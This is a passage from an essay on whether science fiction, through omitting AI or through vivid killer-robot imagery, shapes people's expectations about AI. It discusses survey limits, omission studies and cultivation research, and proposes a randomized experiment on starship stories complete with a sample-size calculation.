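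These surveys can't establish whether people saw the films before forming their expectations. Someone who already expects robots to turn violent will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic. Science fiction fans may also be younger or more interested in technology than other people, and either difference could explain their opinions. Comparing fans with other people could also hide a real effect, because images from famous films circulate in news photographs, jokes and conversation, and people who have never seen the films may have picked up the same ideas. Both surveys also predate most people's own use of AI, which now gives them a basis for their expectations other than films.

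### What stories leave out

The experiments on false facts tested statements that a story contained, whereas the worry about fiction with little AI concerns what it leaves out. Asimov's first Foundation stories show readers billions of human officials, but nobody in them claims that machines will never do office work, so readers have no such claim to accept or reject.

An omission could still mislead readers. If Carroll was right about imagination, someone who has read fifty novels with human pilots may think a human pilot likely in 2400 because they can easily picture one. Readers might also never ask why a person is flying the ship, because the story is about something else. In that case *Dune* should mislead people less than *Star Wars*, because it mentions a ban on thinking machines, so readers at least know that something is missing.

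None of the experiments on stories described so far tested the effect of leaving something out. The closest evidence comes from a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without several branches, including the ignition and the starting system. They should have put about 47% under "all other problems" to cover the missing causes, but put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

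Readers whose only pictures of the far future are human empires might similarly underestimate the probability of other futures. But the effect of omissions could be much weaker in fiction, because a diagram of faults is supposed to be complete, while hardly anyone thinks that a novel lists every possible future.

According to George Gerbner's "cultivation" theory, heavy television viewers gradually come to see the world as television presents it, including who rarely appears in it. A review by James Shanahan and Michael Morgan found an average correlation of about 0.09 between viewing and such beliefs, which means viewing accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those beliefs. Most of this research consists of surveys, so even that figure may partly reflect other differences between heavy and light viewers.

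### An experiment on omission

Researchers could test omission directly by writing several versions of a story about a damaged starship, with the same characters, length and ending, and giving each reader one version at random.

| Version | Who navigates and repairs the ship | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | People, for no stated reason | Whether leaving machines out changes forecasts |
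| Explained | People, because of an old ban on AI | Whether giving a reason weakens the effect |
| Capable machines | The ship's AI, on the captain's orders | Whether putting machines in changes forecasts |
| Unrelated story | Nobody, as there is no ship | What people expect without the starship story |

Readers would estimate the chance that machines will do most of the work in 2400. They would answer separate questions about whether machines will be in control and whether people will be worse off, since a story might change one of these expectations but not the others. They would answer all the questions before reading, straight afterwards and six weeks later.

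Asking about machines could make people notice that the story has none, so half the readers should skip the questions asked before the story. After reading it, everyone should describe an ordinary working day in 2400 in their own words before any question mentions AI. Researchers who didn't know which version each person had read could then count how often machines appeared in the descriptions and record what they did.

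The experiment would need many readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)^2 / *d*^2

people. If *d* is 0.35, as in Braddock and Dillard's review, that is 128 people for each version. If *d* is 0.14, it is 800, or 3,200 for all four, and they would all have to come back six weeks later. Suppose that people's forecasts for 2400 have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Differences of 0.14 and 0.35 standard deviations would then be shifts of about 4 and 9 points. Even these may be too much to expect, since they come from stories that included the message.

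If the experiment found no effect, that wouldn't show that the genre has none. Most participants would have grown up with *Star Wars* or something like it, and one more story might add very little. A better test of long exposure would recruit people who seldom read or watch science fiction and give them a series of stories over several months. A positive result wouldn't show that fiction matters much outside a laboratory, where people also read the news and use AI at work, and either could affect their expectations more than a novel does.

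### Killer robots as a distraction

Fiction could also mislead people by making one kind of machine too vivid. People who picture an armed robot when they think of AI may give less thought to unemployment, surveillance or a slow loss of control. Young and Carpenter point out that campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to get the public's attention, and that the media have adopted the image. In a master's thesis on how people understand AI, Obozintsev found that participants describing AI in their own words drew on killer robots and threatening computers from entertainment.

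But people can fear robots and still worry about their jobs. In Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's survey, the best-known stories about AI were about automation, ahead of AI becoming more powerful than people. Most of the Americans in Nader's survey thought AI could replace human jobs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested distraction more directly, in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants shown news headlines about AI as a threat to human survival became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and lost jobs, which already worried people more. Headlines are less absorbing than films, so a good film might distract people more. Still, the experiments are better evidence than the surveys, and they count against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others.

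Stories about killer robots may correct part of the picture that fiction with little AI gives. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* has at least pictured a future with very capable machines. The film is less useful for understanding how people might lose control, because its machines take over by force. People who expect a war may not recognise a loss of control that happens through procurement contracts and software updates. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't rule this out, because they covered harms that people already knew to worry about.
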